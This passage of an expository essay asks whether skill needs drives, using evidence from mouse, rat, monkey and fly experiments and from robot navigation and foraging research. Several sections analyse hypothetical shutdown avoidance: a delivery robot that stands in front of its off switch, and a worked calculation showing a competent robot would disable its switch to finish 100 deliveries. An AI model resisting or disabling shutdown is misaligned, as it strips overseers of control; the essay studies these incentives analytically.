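Robinson and colleagues also used a virus to repair the gene in neurons that supply dopamine to the dorsal striatum. The 13 treated mice learned the lever task as well as normal mice. Seven of them then worked as hard as normal mice when food required more presses, up to 300 for six pellets.

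| Treatment | What it does | What the mice can then do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Register a shortage of sugar, prefer sweet water | Enough eating to survive |
| Caffeine | Stimulates movement and feeding without dopamine | Move, eat, learn which arm of a maze holds food | Heading for the food, learning which lever pays |
| L-dopa | Supplies dopamine throughout the brain's dopamine system | Move, eat, learn both tasks and act on what they learned | Nothing obvious, until it wears off |
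| Virus | Restores dopamine mainly in the dorsal striatum | Feed, learn the lever task, work hard for food | Most dopamine signalling elsewhere |

### What a missing chemical can't tell us

These results are harder to interpret because removing dopamine affects movement as well as wanting, and researchers still disagree about its role in learning. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a debate over whether to modify or abandon the field's standard theory of dopamine and reward. The treatments also have side effects. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their caffeine dose might itself have disrupted learning, perhaps by making the mice more anxious or more inclined to explore.

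Dopamine-deficient mice may starve partly because they have physical difficulty eating, not only because they lack motivation. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017) filmed the mice in their home cages at night, one day and three days after their last dose of L-dopa. By the third day, dopamine in the striatum was too low to detect. The mice still went to a soft gel food about as often as normal mice and spent about as long eating, but they took in less. Fujita and colleagues conclude that the mice were still motivated to eat, and suggest they may have had trouble swallowing.

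A brain that has never had normal dopamine can also adapt to the lack of it. Fujita and colleagues note that mice lacking a particular dopamine receptor from birth moved about normally, whereas mice became inactive if they lost it later. Similarly, losing dopamine neurons severely impairs movement if the loss is sudden, but not if it is gradual. So normal mice might depend on dopamine to do something even if mutant mice can still do it.

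The mice in these experiments had also grown up with motivation. Fujita and colleagues report that such mice survive to adulthood because they receive L-dopa every day from two weeks of age. By the time a mouse was given caffeine and entered a maze, it had spent part of each day for months moving, eating and exploring with dopamine in its brain. The maze result shows that an experienced mouse can learn something new with very little "wanting", but not that a mouse could gain that experience with so little. Experimenters can't easily test this, because a mouse that never wants food will die.

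### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik removed the reward but left the drive in place. They ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards.

In Tolman and Honzik's experiment, a third group of rats found no food in the maze for ten days, then was rewarded with food from day 11. By day 12 it had caught up with the always-rewarded group, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, and Ormrod (2008) adds that it went on to do better. If rats learned only when food rewarded the right turns, this group would have started learning only on day 11. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food but had no reason to use what they knew. Psychologists call this latent learning.

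The caffeine mice did much the same thing, and Tolman and Honzik's rats had normal brains, so an odd mutation can't explain the result. But Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* labels all three groups of rats as hungry. Hunger may have kept the unrewarded rats searching, and curiosity may have helped. They also improved slightly before any food appeared, possibly because they were taken out of the maze when they reached the end. The experiment therefore shows that an animal can learn its way around without being rewarded for each correct turn, but not that an animal with no motives would learn anything.

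### Puzzles for their own sake

In a study published in 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer left mechanical puzzles made of parts such as hooks, pins and hasps in the cages of four rhesus monkeys for 12 days. The monkeys learned to take the puzzles apart even though they got no reward for solving them. When the experimenters later added food, it tended to disrupt the monkeys' performance.

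This was hard to reconcile with the leading theory of the time, Clark Hull's, which explained all motivation as the reduction of uncomfortable states such as hunger and thirst (textbook page *competence motivation*). Deci and Ryan (2000) note that such theories had no good explanation for curious exploration, play or handling objects, none of which obviously reduced any drive.

White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, proposed that animals and people have a separate motive, which he called effectance, to affect their surroundings and become competent at dealing with them. Mammals are born with few skills and need a lot of practice. They get much of it through play and exploration, when they are safe and no bodily need is pressing. On White's account, this practice helps them survive only later. Artificial curiosity follows a similar idea.

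White's argument is the best support from animal research for the claim that learning requires motives, but it supports only part of premise 1. The monkeys didn't need hunger to learn the puzzles, and solving them didn't help the monkeys survive. If a motive was necessary, it was something like curiosity. Even that is uncertain, because Harlow's team showed that monkeys learn when food is absent but didn't show that they fail to learn when curiosity is absent. The argument also risks being circular, because if the only evidence for a drive to handle things is that monkeys handle things, the drive doesn't explain why they do it.

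The evolutionary history of these animals also leaves open whether their competence requires drives. Natural selection shaped their brains, including the circuits that let an insect steer home, but it is not a drive inside an animal. A mutation that improves an insect's steering can spread because the insects that carry it leave more offspring, whether or not they want anything. Engineers can likewise select a robot for its skill whether or not it wants anything.

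### Spoiling the food

These experiments all test whether an animal can learn or act without a motive. Another method, outcome devaluation, tests whether a trained animal is still acting for the sake of the outcome used to train it. Experimenters make the outcome less valuable to the animal and observe how the action changes, if at all.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the rest an aversion to the second food, by making them ill after they ate it.

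Finally they let the rats press the lever again, but no food came out. The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the others. Because no food arrived, they couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to food they now disliked. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives this food and that this food is bad. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were equally strong, so the difference wasn't due to one group feeling sicker.

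Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it changes in this way, and a habit if it continues unchanged. Practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In 1982 Adams reported that an aversion to the food reduced rats' pressing after 100 rewarded presses, but made little difference after 500. Rats also form habits more readily when food becomes available after unpredictable intervals than when it depends on how often they press.

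Even a drive's influence on a goal-directed action may depend on learning. In one set of experiments, thirsty rats worked harder for a particular drink if they had previously tasted it when very thirsty, so thirst alone did not give the drink its full value.

Habits matter most for premise 1. A rat with a well-practised habit presses a lever efficiently for a food it would now refuse to eat. It needed to want that food to learn the action, but not to keep performing it. The goal that built a skill can therefore become irrelevant to the skill's use. The experiment doesn't produce skill without any drive, because the rat is still hungry in general. Pressing a lever is also a very simple skill, and an animal that has to find another route when one is blocked can't rely on a single fixed response.

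### The same test for a robot

Engineers could run a version of this test on an artificial policy. Suppose a robot has learned from rewards to fetch coffee from one cupboard and tea from another. Coffee earns 10 points and tea earns 8, and each cupboard contains the expected drink nine times out of ten. The household then stops wanting coffee, so fetching it now earns nothing.

A robot that plans can work out the value of opening a cupboard, $a$, from what it expects to find there:

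$$V(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o),$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the chance of outcome $o$ and $u(o)$ is what that outcome is worth now. Before the change, the coffee cupboard is worth 9 and the tea cupboard 7.2. Once somebody sets $u(\text{coffee})$ to 0, the coffee cupboard is worth 0 and the robot goes for tea straight away.

A robot that uses stored estimates, like the Q-learner in the corridor example, stores the number 9 for opening the coffee cupboard but no record of why. It will keep fetching coffee until unrewarded trips bring that number down. If each unrewarded trip reduces the estimate by a tenth, it falls to 8.1, 7.29 and then 6.56, and the robot switches to tea after three trips. An experimenter could easily miss three trips, so the test has to prevent any learning while it runs.

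The full procedure would follow Adams and Dickinson closely:

1. Train several copies of the policy to fetch both drinks.
2. Away from the cupboards, teach half of the copies that coffee is now worthless and the other half that tea is.
3. Freeze the weights, empty both cupboards, and count how often each copy opens each one.
4. Fill the cupboards and allow learning again, to check that both lessons worked equally well.

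Using two groups controls for the possibility that the extra training simply makes the robot worse at opening cupboards. The policy must also have a way to learn that coffee has lost its value. A fixed network that receives only camera images can't learn this, so it will fail the test, and its designers will learn nothing new from the failure.

A pass also needs careful interpretation. A robot trained to copy people might leave the coffee cupboard shut when told that nobody wants coffee, because that is what people do. Its behaviour would depend on the outcome's value, which is some evidence of agency in the thin sense. But this wouldn't show that the robot had chosen the goal or would still have it tomorrow.

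The test could be most useful for behaviour around an off switch. For the delivery robot that learned in training to stand in front of its switch, an engineer could cancel the deliveries and see whether it still stands there. If it moves away, it was blocking the switch in order to complete the deliveries, and a task goal that ends on time will probably solve the problem. If it stays, it is acting out of habit, so changing its goal won't help and the engineer will have to train the behaviour out. Adams's rats passed the test after 100 rewarded presses but failed it after 500, so engineers should repeat it as training continues.

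## Finding the way and what it requires a system to represent

The devaluation test infers a goal from what an animal does, but biologists studying one part of practical competence, keeping to a direction, have looked for the goal in the brain. They found cells in a fly's brain whose activity represents the direction the fly is aiming for, and they changed its course by switching some of those cells on. Engineers have also built machines that find their way without needing anything for themselves. Navigation is therefore a good case for examining what sort of goal a skill needs.

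### The ant's running sum

On journeys of up to a kilometre, the desert ant *Cataglyphis* can wander in search of food and then walk straight back to its nest. It relies on path integration, which means keeping a running estimate of its position relative to the nest. Ants measure distance by counting steps and by how fast the ground moves past, according to van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon (2024), in *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots*. They take direction from the sun and the polarisation of light in the sky.

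Each stretch of walking adds a small vector to the estimate. If the ant walks a distance $d_t$ in direction $\theta_t$, measured clockwise from north, its position (east, north) becomes

$$\mathbf{p}_t=\mathbf{p}_{t-1}+d_t\,(\sin\theta_t,\ \cos\theta_t).$$

The way home is $-\mathbf{p}_t$. Suppose an ant walks three legs before it finds a dead beetle:

| Leg | Position afterwards (east, north) | Straight way home |
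|---|---|---|
| 50 m east | (50, 0) | 50 m, due west |
| 40 m north | (50, 40) | 64 m, 51° west of south |
| 20 m west | (30, 40) | 50 m, 37° west of south |

The ant has walked 110 metres and is now 50 metres from home, along a straight line it has never walked before. It can work out this direct route without a map or a record of the three stretches it walked. It only needs to keep two numbers updated as it moves, such as its distance and direction from home.

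The destination also takes only two numbers to represent, which are (0, 0) for the nest. If the ant stored (30, 40), it could return for the rest of the beetle by subtracting its current position from those coordinates. Van Dijk and colleagues mention a hypothesis that insects store several places as positions relative to the nest. The subtraction doesn't include hunger, though hunger may be why the ant went out.

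The method doesn't correct earlier errors. If the ant misjudges its direction by 5° on the first leg only, its estimate of the nest's position will stay 4.4 metres off, however carefully it walks afterwards. Insects therefore also use remembered views. In one model, a bee remembers where landmarks appear in its view at the goal, and later moves until they appear in the same places again.

### How a fly turns towards its goal

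An animal that knows which way to go must also turn that way. Two papers show how fruit flies do this: *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024). Both teams held a fly in place on a floating ball and surrounded it with a display showing a bright bar. The bar moved as the fly turned the ball, so it behaved like a distant sun. Flies in this setup often pick a seemingly arbitrary direction and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths.

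Mussells Pires and colleagues recorded from two groups of cells, called EPG and FC2. In each group, a patch of neighbouring cells is active, and its position represents a compass direction. To find out which direction each group represents, the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90°, as if the fly had been turned. The active patch moved by about 90° in the EPG cells but stayed where it was in the FC2 cells, and the fly then turned back to its old course. EPG cells therefore signal the fly's current heading, and FC2 cells signal its goal direction.

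A third group, the PFL3 cells, receives both signals. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a study of the wiring in this part of the brain, had already suggested that these cells direct turns towards a goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues describe the firing of one such cell as

$$f\big(\cos(H-H_{\text{pref}})+d\cos(G-G_{\text{pref}})\big),$$

where $H$ is the heading, $G$ the goal direction, $H_{\text{pref}}$ and $G_{\text{pref}}$ the angles the cell responds to most, and $d$ the relative strength of the goal signal. The function $f$ curves upwards, so a cell fires much harder when both inputs are high together. Without that curve, the waves would cancel out when added up over all the cells.

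Some PFL3 cells send their output to the right side of the brain and some to the left, and their preferred headings are shifted in opposite directions. Squaring is a simple stand-in for $f$. With angles measured clockwise and a shift of $s$, the total activity on each side, leaving out a constant and a scale factor, is then

$$R=\cos(H-G+s),\qquad L=\cos(H-G-s),\qquad R-L=2\sin s\,\sin(G-H).$$

The fly turns right when $R$ is larger and left when $L$ is. In the recordings, each side was most active when the fly faced about 70° away from its goal. Using 70° for $s$ gives these values:

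| Where the goal is | Right side | Left side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0, no turn |
| 30° to the right | 0.77 | −0.17 | 0.94, turn right |
| 90° to the right | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.88, turn right harder |
| Directly behind | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0, no turn |

The last row shows a flaw, because a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no signal to turn. Devices that keep an antenna or other instrument pointed at a target can have the same problem. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn fast in this position and traced this to another group of cells, PFL2, which is most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Stimulating these cells made flies turn in an unpredictable direction. Either direction works, because any turn away from this position lets the PFL3 cells take over the steering.

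### A goal that someone else can set

Mussells Pires and colleagues then set the goal themselves by making FC2 cells sensitive to light and activating them with a laser at one of two sites, about half the width of the structure apart. If the position of the active patch represents the goal, the fly should switch between two opposite directions. The flies' headings for the two sites differed by 166° on average, close to the expected 180°.

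Wind can also set the goal. Air blew at the flies from one direction for 30 seconds, and they turned into it. When the air stopped and the researchers moved the bar by 180°, the flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from, which they could remember for several minutes. Some flies did this for all six wind directions tested. Flies with silenced EPG cells still turned into the wind while it blew, since they could react to air on one side of the body without a compass. They didn't return to the wind's direction afterwards, because they needed the compass to keep a goal.

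The fly's goal is one variable, an angle, and events outside the animal can overwrite it. The angle doesn't encode a reason for going that way. The rest of the circuit works the same whether the wind or a laser set the angle.

The flies did have needs, though. An earlier study found that flies typically hold a course like this after 8 to 16 hours without food and at 34°C, and the researchers kept the flies on plain gel for about 14 hours before the laser experiment. Flies that were standing still when the laser came on were slower or less likely to reach the new direction. Hunger and warmth seem to have helped get the flies walking, while the laser determined where they went. This roughly matches Woodworth's view that drives switch skills on. Nobody has shown that a well-fed, resting fly would respond to the laser equally well.

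Parts of the mechanism are still unknown. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 patch drift while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, so the lasting memory may be stored elsewhere, perhaps in the strength of connections between cells. Westeinde and colleagues think the brain can adjust how strongly the fly steers towards a goal, for example more strongly when the goal is valuable and less strongly when exploring would help. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes a steering neuron, DNa02, that combines the goal signal with competing signals from smell and temperature.

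### A drone that goes back the way it came

Van Dijk and colleagues built the ant's two methods, path integration and remembered views, into a 56-gram drone whose processor has 192 kilobytes of memory. The standard way for robots to navigate by camera is to build an accurate map, which can take hundreds of megabytes or more for a space of tens of square metres.

On the way out, the drone records how far it has moved in each direction and now and then takes a panoramic picture. It averages each picture down to a single row of pixels and keeps only the coarsest pattern of light and dark, which takes up 16 bytes. On the way back it repeats these steps:

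1. Fly the recorded distance and direction towards the place where it took the last picture.
2. Compare the current view with that picture, and move so as to make the difference smaller.
3. When the two match, reset the position estimate, which removes the accumulated error, and set off for the next picture.

In a test of the second step alone, eight of nine flights from up to about 2 metres away ended within roughly half a metre of the target. With the complete method, the drone returned along a 56-metre route of repeated U shapes, using 31 pictures and 0.65 kilobytes of memory in total. It also covered 100 metres, but by flying back and forth along a 5-metre line and correcting its position against a single picture. When it flew the same line without the picture, its error grew substantially.

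The drone has nothing like hunger. Its battery limited how far it could fly, but it has no concern for the battery, which people charge. Its goal is the start of the route, and it finds its way there much as an ant would, with important exceptions. It can't take a straight line home or fly to another place it has visited, and it needs the route to stay clear of obstacles. It also fails in a long corridor with uniform walls, because every view looks the same. TU Delft MAVLab's *Ant insights lead to robot navigation breakthrough* suggests using such drones to check stock in warehouses or crops in greenhouses, where a user may only want the drone to return to base.

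### Blind agents that learn a map

Engineers wrote the drone's rules by hand. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied what a network would learn without being given rules for navigating. They trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning in digital copies of real houses. At the start of each episode, the agent received the coordinates of a destination, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. It could step forward, turn left, turn right or stop, for up to 2,000 steps, and it earned reward for getting closer and for arriving. It could sense its own movement but had no camera or touch sensor.

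These blind agents reached the destination 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in. An agent with a depth camera succeeded about as often in earlier work, but took shorter routes. Path efficiency, which compares the route taken with the shortest possible one, was 62.9% for the blind agents and 83% for the agent that could see. An agent that simply headed for the goal and followed any wall it hit had a path efficiency of only 46%, even when it was told which way to turn at each wall.

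The blind agents learned to follow walls too, and to recognise when they had bumped into one. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in an agent's memory were enough to determine with 96% accuracy whether its last move had ended in a collision. Agents without memory almost never reached their destination, and performance improved as memory was lengthened to about a thousand steps.

To find out what was in the memory, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent reach its destination, copied its memory into a second agent, and sent the second agent on the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts and reached 85% efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first. The copied memory accounts for only about 13 points of that difference, because second agents that started with a blank memory were also more efficient than the first. The copied memory helped just as much on the return trip, which a list of turns in the original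 order would not have done.

The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where it agreed with the real plan by the total area that either covered. The average score was 32.5%, against 12.5% when the network worked from the memory of an untrained agent that had followed the same path. The map was rough and left out the agent's detours, keeping mainly what mattered for reaching the goal.

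Not every agent built a map. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes and failed completely in new houses. The researchers also found no convincing evidence of a floor plan in the memories of agents that could see. They guess that a network builds a map only when the problem has no easier solution. Each agent's memory is wiped at the end of an episode, which erases both the map and the destination.

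### What the world-model theorem proves

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent could do without an internal model of its surroundings, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have one.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

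The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities never change, and the agent can see everything relevant. The agent receives a goal and always responds to the same situation in the same way. A goal can be a sequence of steps, and it can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, $n$. For any goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any policy could have.

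The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between alternatives. Suppose a sticky kitchen drawer opens on 70% of pulls and shuts again after each one. A tester gives a robot the goal of either raising its left arm and then opening the drawer on at most $k$ of ten pulls, or raising its right arm and then opening it on more than $k$ of ten pulls. The robot can't affect how often the drawer opens, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative.

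If $k$ is 6, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, and a good robot raises its right arm. If $k$ is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 62%, and it raises its left. A robot that always comes within 10% of the best possible result can't get either choice wrong. The tester sees the robot switch arms at 7 out of 10 and concludes that the drawer opens about 70% of the time. Because the tester learns this from the robot's first movement, without anyone having to pull the drawer, the information must already have been in the policy.

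Longer sequences give more precise answers. Writing $\hat P$ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each pull counts as two steps, one for pulling and one for the result, and raising the arm adds one more. With $\delta$ at 10%, ten pulls are enough to estimate the drawer's 70% probability to within 15 percentage points, and a hundred pulls to within 5. In a small simulated world of 20 states, the method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

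The theorem doesn't cover agents concerned only with what happens next. Suppose a robot has one try at the drawer and can push or pull. It only needs to know which works more often, so it would pull whether the success rates for pulling and pushing were 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all such immediate goals while its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. Goals with many steps are different because they make the agent compare the drawer's success rate with a number the tester can vary.

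*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, which brings it closer to real robots. But the proof doesn't apply to most of the navigators described here, because the fly circuit, the drone and the blind agents each handle one kind of goal. The evidence for maps in the blind agents therefore has to come from examining their memories. Richens and colleagues also stress that their theorem shows only that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

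### Foresight without a lasting goal

To navigate to a known place, a system needs a task goal, which can be as small as an angle or a pair of coordinates, and enough memory to track its progress. It needs a predictive model only if it has to manage many different goals with many steps. The drone and the blind agents had a destination, but no drives, curiosity or way of maintaining themselves. An animal searching for food it hasn't yet found doesn't have a destination.

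The drone meets none of the four incentive conditions. It follows a fixed rule, and neither a planner nor training selects its behaviour based on the consequences. The blind agents come closer, because reward shaped their behaviour and ending an episode early would have reduced their reward. But their houses contain no switch, so they could neither affect a switch-off nor learn about one. They also learned to end each trip themselves, since an episode counted as a success only if the agent chose to stop near its destination.

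A world model makes the fourth condition easier to meet. A robot without one has to learn about its switch from experience, whereas a robot with one may be able to predict that the person walking towards it will switch it off. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model includes the switch. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out being switched off for good. It also allows mistakes about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, the error allowed at a hundred repetitions is slightly more than one percentage point, so the model could put the chance at zero.

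A world model lets a system predict what will happen without giving it a persistent goal. A robot could predict what will happen to a kitchen overnight, for example, without caring about the outcome. In the theorem, the goal is an input that somebody can change at any time, and the same predictions can be used for the new goal.

A long task can still lead a system to disable its off switch before the task ends. Suppose the delivery robot, which has a 1% chance of being permanently switched off before each delivery, has the single goal of completing 100 deliveries. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 37% of the time. If it can disable the switch without penalty, the best possible policy always succeeds, so a robot that has to come within 10% of the best must disable the switch by the eleventh delivery. Disabling the switch would count as doing the job well under the theorem's standard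 of competence.

The person setting the task can avoid this by changing the goal to, for example, "complete 100 deliveries or be switched off by a person". But the robot would then have a reason to get someone to switch it off, since that may be much easier than making 100 deliveries.

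## Exploring and foraging with and without curiosity

An animal that doesn't know where food is needs some way of deciding where to look and when to give up. Very simple rules can produce much of this behaviour in a machine, and engineers have trained robots to search by copying recorded routes, so a machine that searches well isn't necessarily curious. Curiosity helps most when a machine learns by trial and error and almost never gets a reward.

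### Search rules that need no curiosity

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is too small to sense reliably which side of its body has more food nearby. Instead, it compares the present with the recent past:

1. Swim in a fairly straight line for about a second.
2. Check whether the concentration of food has risen over the last few seconds.
3. If it has, keep swimming for longer.
4. If it hasn't, tumble on the spot for about a tenth of a second and set off in a new, largely random direction.

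A bacterium can get closer to food without working out where the food is. If its runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds and its runs away from it last 1 second, a bacterium swimming at 20 micrometres a second gets 10 micrometres closer with each pair of runs.

Worms and flies use a different rule, which biologists call area-restricted search. After eating, the animal turns often, which keeps it near where it found food. The longer it goes without finding more, the less it turns. A roundworm that has lost its food searches nearby for about 15 minutes and then moves off in long, fairly straight stretches. The rule works well for food that comes in clumps, and the animal only needs some trace of how long ago it last ate.

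In 1997 the roboticist Brian Yamauchi published a rule for robots that map buildings. The project page *Frontier-Based Exploration* describes a Nomad 200 robot that used it to explore a real office:

1. Divide the floor into small cells and mark each one as open, occupied or unknown.
2. Find the open cells that border unknown ones, and group neighbouring cells into "frontiers", leaving out very small groups.
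3. Drive to the nearest frontier that the robot can reach.
4. Scan the surroundings, update the map and start again, until no reachable frontier is left.

This robot heads for unmapped places, as a curious animal would, but its program contains no reward for novelty and the search ends when the map is complete. None of these rules meets the first incentive condition. The bacterium and the worm react to recent food, and the robot compares distances, so none of them chooses a movement because of how it would affect them later.

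### When to leave a patch

A bird in a berry bush picks quickly at first and more slowly as the berries run out, but it eats nothing while flying to the next bush. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out the best time to leave, in what biologists call the marginal value theorem. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, give the rule for patches that are all alike. The forager should leave after a time $t^*$ that satisfies

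$$F'(t^*)=\frac{F(t^*)}{T+t^*},$$

where $F(t)$ is the food gathered after time $t$ in a patch and $T$ is the travel time between patches. The left side is the rate at which food is still coming in. The right side is the average rate over a whole cycle of travelling and eating. The bird should go when the bush is doing no better than that average.

Suppose that $F(t)=G\,t/(t+a)$, where $G$ is the number of berries on the bush and $a$ is the time it takes to pick half of them. Then

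$$\frac{Ga}{(t+a)^2}=\frac{Gt}{(t+a)(T+t)}\;\Rightarrow\; a(T+t)=t(t+a)\;\Rightarrow\; t^*=\sqrt{aT}.$$

If $a$ is 1 minute, the best stay is 2 minutes when the next bush is 4 minutes away and 3 minutes when it is 9 minutes away. The table shows this for bushes with 12 berries.

| Minutes in each bush | Berries picked | Berries per minute, 4-minute trip | Berries per minute, 9-minute trip |
|---|---|---|---|
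| 1 | 6 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 8 | **1.33** | 0.73 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.29 | **0.75** |
| 4 | 9.6 | 1.20 | 0.74 |

Doubling the berries on every bush doesn't change when the bird should leave, because the number of berries cancels out. If bushes differ, the bird should leave some bushes as soon as it arrives. Calcagno and colleagues also prove that improving one kind of patch shortens the best stay in every other kind worth using.

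The formula has no term for hunger or interest in new bushes. A forager can follow the rule by tracking two numbers, its current rate and its long-run average, and a fruit-picking robot could do the same. Either gets the best long-run result without looking ahead, as long as future bushes resemble those it has already visited. Real animals follow the rule only loosely. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* attributes the variation in their leaving times to randomness in how they choose.

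Learning when to leave a patch is harder than following the rule. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) points out that a learner has to compare food rates over short and long periods, and may have to try leaving at many stages of a patch's decline. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents in a world with two patches. The reward fell by about 1% with each step an agent spent in a patch, and there was no reward outside the patches. An agent that learned a world model and used it to imagine up to 15 steps ahead came to leave at about the time the theorem gives as optimal.

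Fonseca and colleagues attribute the agent's good foraging to its ability to anticipate that the patch will run down. They compared it with two agents that had no world model, but those agents also used different learning algorithms, so the world model may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the agent learned to forage well from an ordinary reward for food.

### Robots that learned to search by copying

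A robot can also learn to explore from recordings of other robots. In *NoMaD*, Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023) gave a small wheeled robot a photograph of a place and had it find that place in buildings and outdoor areas it had never visited. They trained its policy on more than 100 hours of recorded journeys by several kinds of robot. The policy received recent camera images and the goal photograph, and learned to reproduce the next few recorded movements.

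In half of the training examples, a setting called the goal mask hid the photograph, so the network had to predict the robot's movements without information about its destination. It learned to follow corridors, avoid pillars, and treat left and right as equally sensible at a junction. Averaging the two would send the robot straight into the wall, so the network generates each movement by refining random noise in ten steps, which lets it settle on one side. To make the trained robot explore, the user switches the mask on.

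NoMaD succeeded in 98% of its searches, with an average of 0.2 collisions per search. The best earlier system succeeded in 77%, with an average of 1.7 collisions and a network more than 15 times as large. A policy that Sridhar and colleagues trained only to move without a goal also succeeded in 98%, so learning to pursue goals as well did not reduce NoMaD's success rate. But the masked policy only proposes movements. A separate planner chooses among them by sending the robot towards frontiers, so a rule much like Yamauchi's still directed the search over longer distances.

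In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to copy a program that knew where every object was in about 200,000 computer-generated houses. The program always took the shortest path and never searched. The robot received only camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug". Earlier attempts to train robots on shortest paths had gone badly. On one benchmark, such robots found their object 4.4% of the time, against about 35% for robots that had copied people.

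SPOC found its object in 57.0% of trials in new simulated houses. It looked into rooms and retraced its steps, although no route in its training data did this. It probably did so because, unlike its teacher, it didn't know where the object was. When it looks for a mug from a hallway, it imitates routes that turned into the kitchen or the bedroom, roughly in proportion to how often mugs were in each. If it finds no mug in the kitchen, the most similar training routes are those that started in a kitchen without a mug, and those lead out of the door.

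Ehsani and colleagues also tried a teacher that explored until it saw the object, and the robot trained on its routes did worse, at 46.5%. Using more varied houses helped more. The robot scored 57.0% when its training routes came from 10,000 houses and 43.5% when the same number of routes came from 100. A version trained on four tasks found its object in 55% of trials, but in 85% when the simulator identified the objects in view, so it failed mostly because it didn't recognise objects. In real buildings, without further training, the robot succeeded in 50% of object searches, and a version with a separate object detector succeeded in 83.3%.

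This evidence bears directly on premise 1. A robot that copies people may owe its skill to their curiosity, but SPOC copied a teacher that had none. SPOC's training also scored only how well it matched the teacher's next action, so staying switched on did not improve its score.

Newer systems have surpassed both. In 2024, PoliFormer reached a success rate of 85.5% on the same object search, using reinforcement learning in simulation instead of copying. Household robots such as π0.5 and Helix 2.5 now attempt whole chores in unfamiliar homes.

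### Rewarding a machine for curiosity

Trial-and-error learning works poorly when rewards are rare. Suppose a robot gets a reward only after making ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. If it acts at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until its first success, training has nothing to reinforce. A curiosity bonus rewards it for reaching something new along the way, so at each step it learns from $e_t+i_t$, the ordinary reward plus the bonus.

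In a world with few states, the bonus can simply shrink with the number of earlier visits, for example as $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. But a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so a count of images would treat everything as new. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used surprise instead. Their agent predicts what will follow from its action and earns more when the prediction is wrong:

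$$i_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a compressed description of what the agent sees next, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is its prediction of that description, and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. A second network learns the description by predicting which action led from one view to the next, so the description tends to leave out things the agent cannot affect. In the games VizDoom and Super Mario Bros., an agent with curiosity needed much less experience to reach a distant goal, and what it learned helped it explore new levels faster.

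A bonus for surprise has a well-known flaw, the "noisy TV" problem. A television showing random static remains surprising however long a robot watches it. In this invented example, the robot's prediction error for a new cupboard halves with each look:

| Look | Error for cupboard | Error for television | Improvement for cupboard | Improvement for television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.5 | | |
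| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

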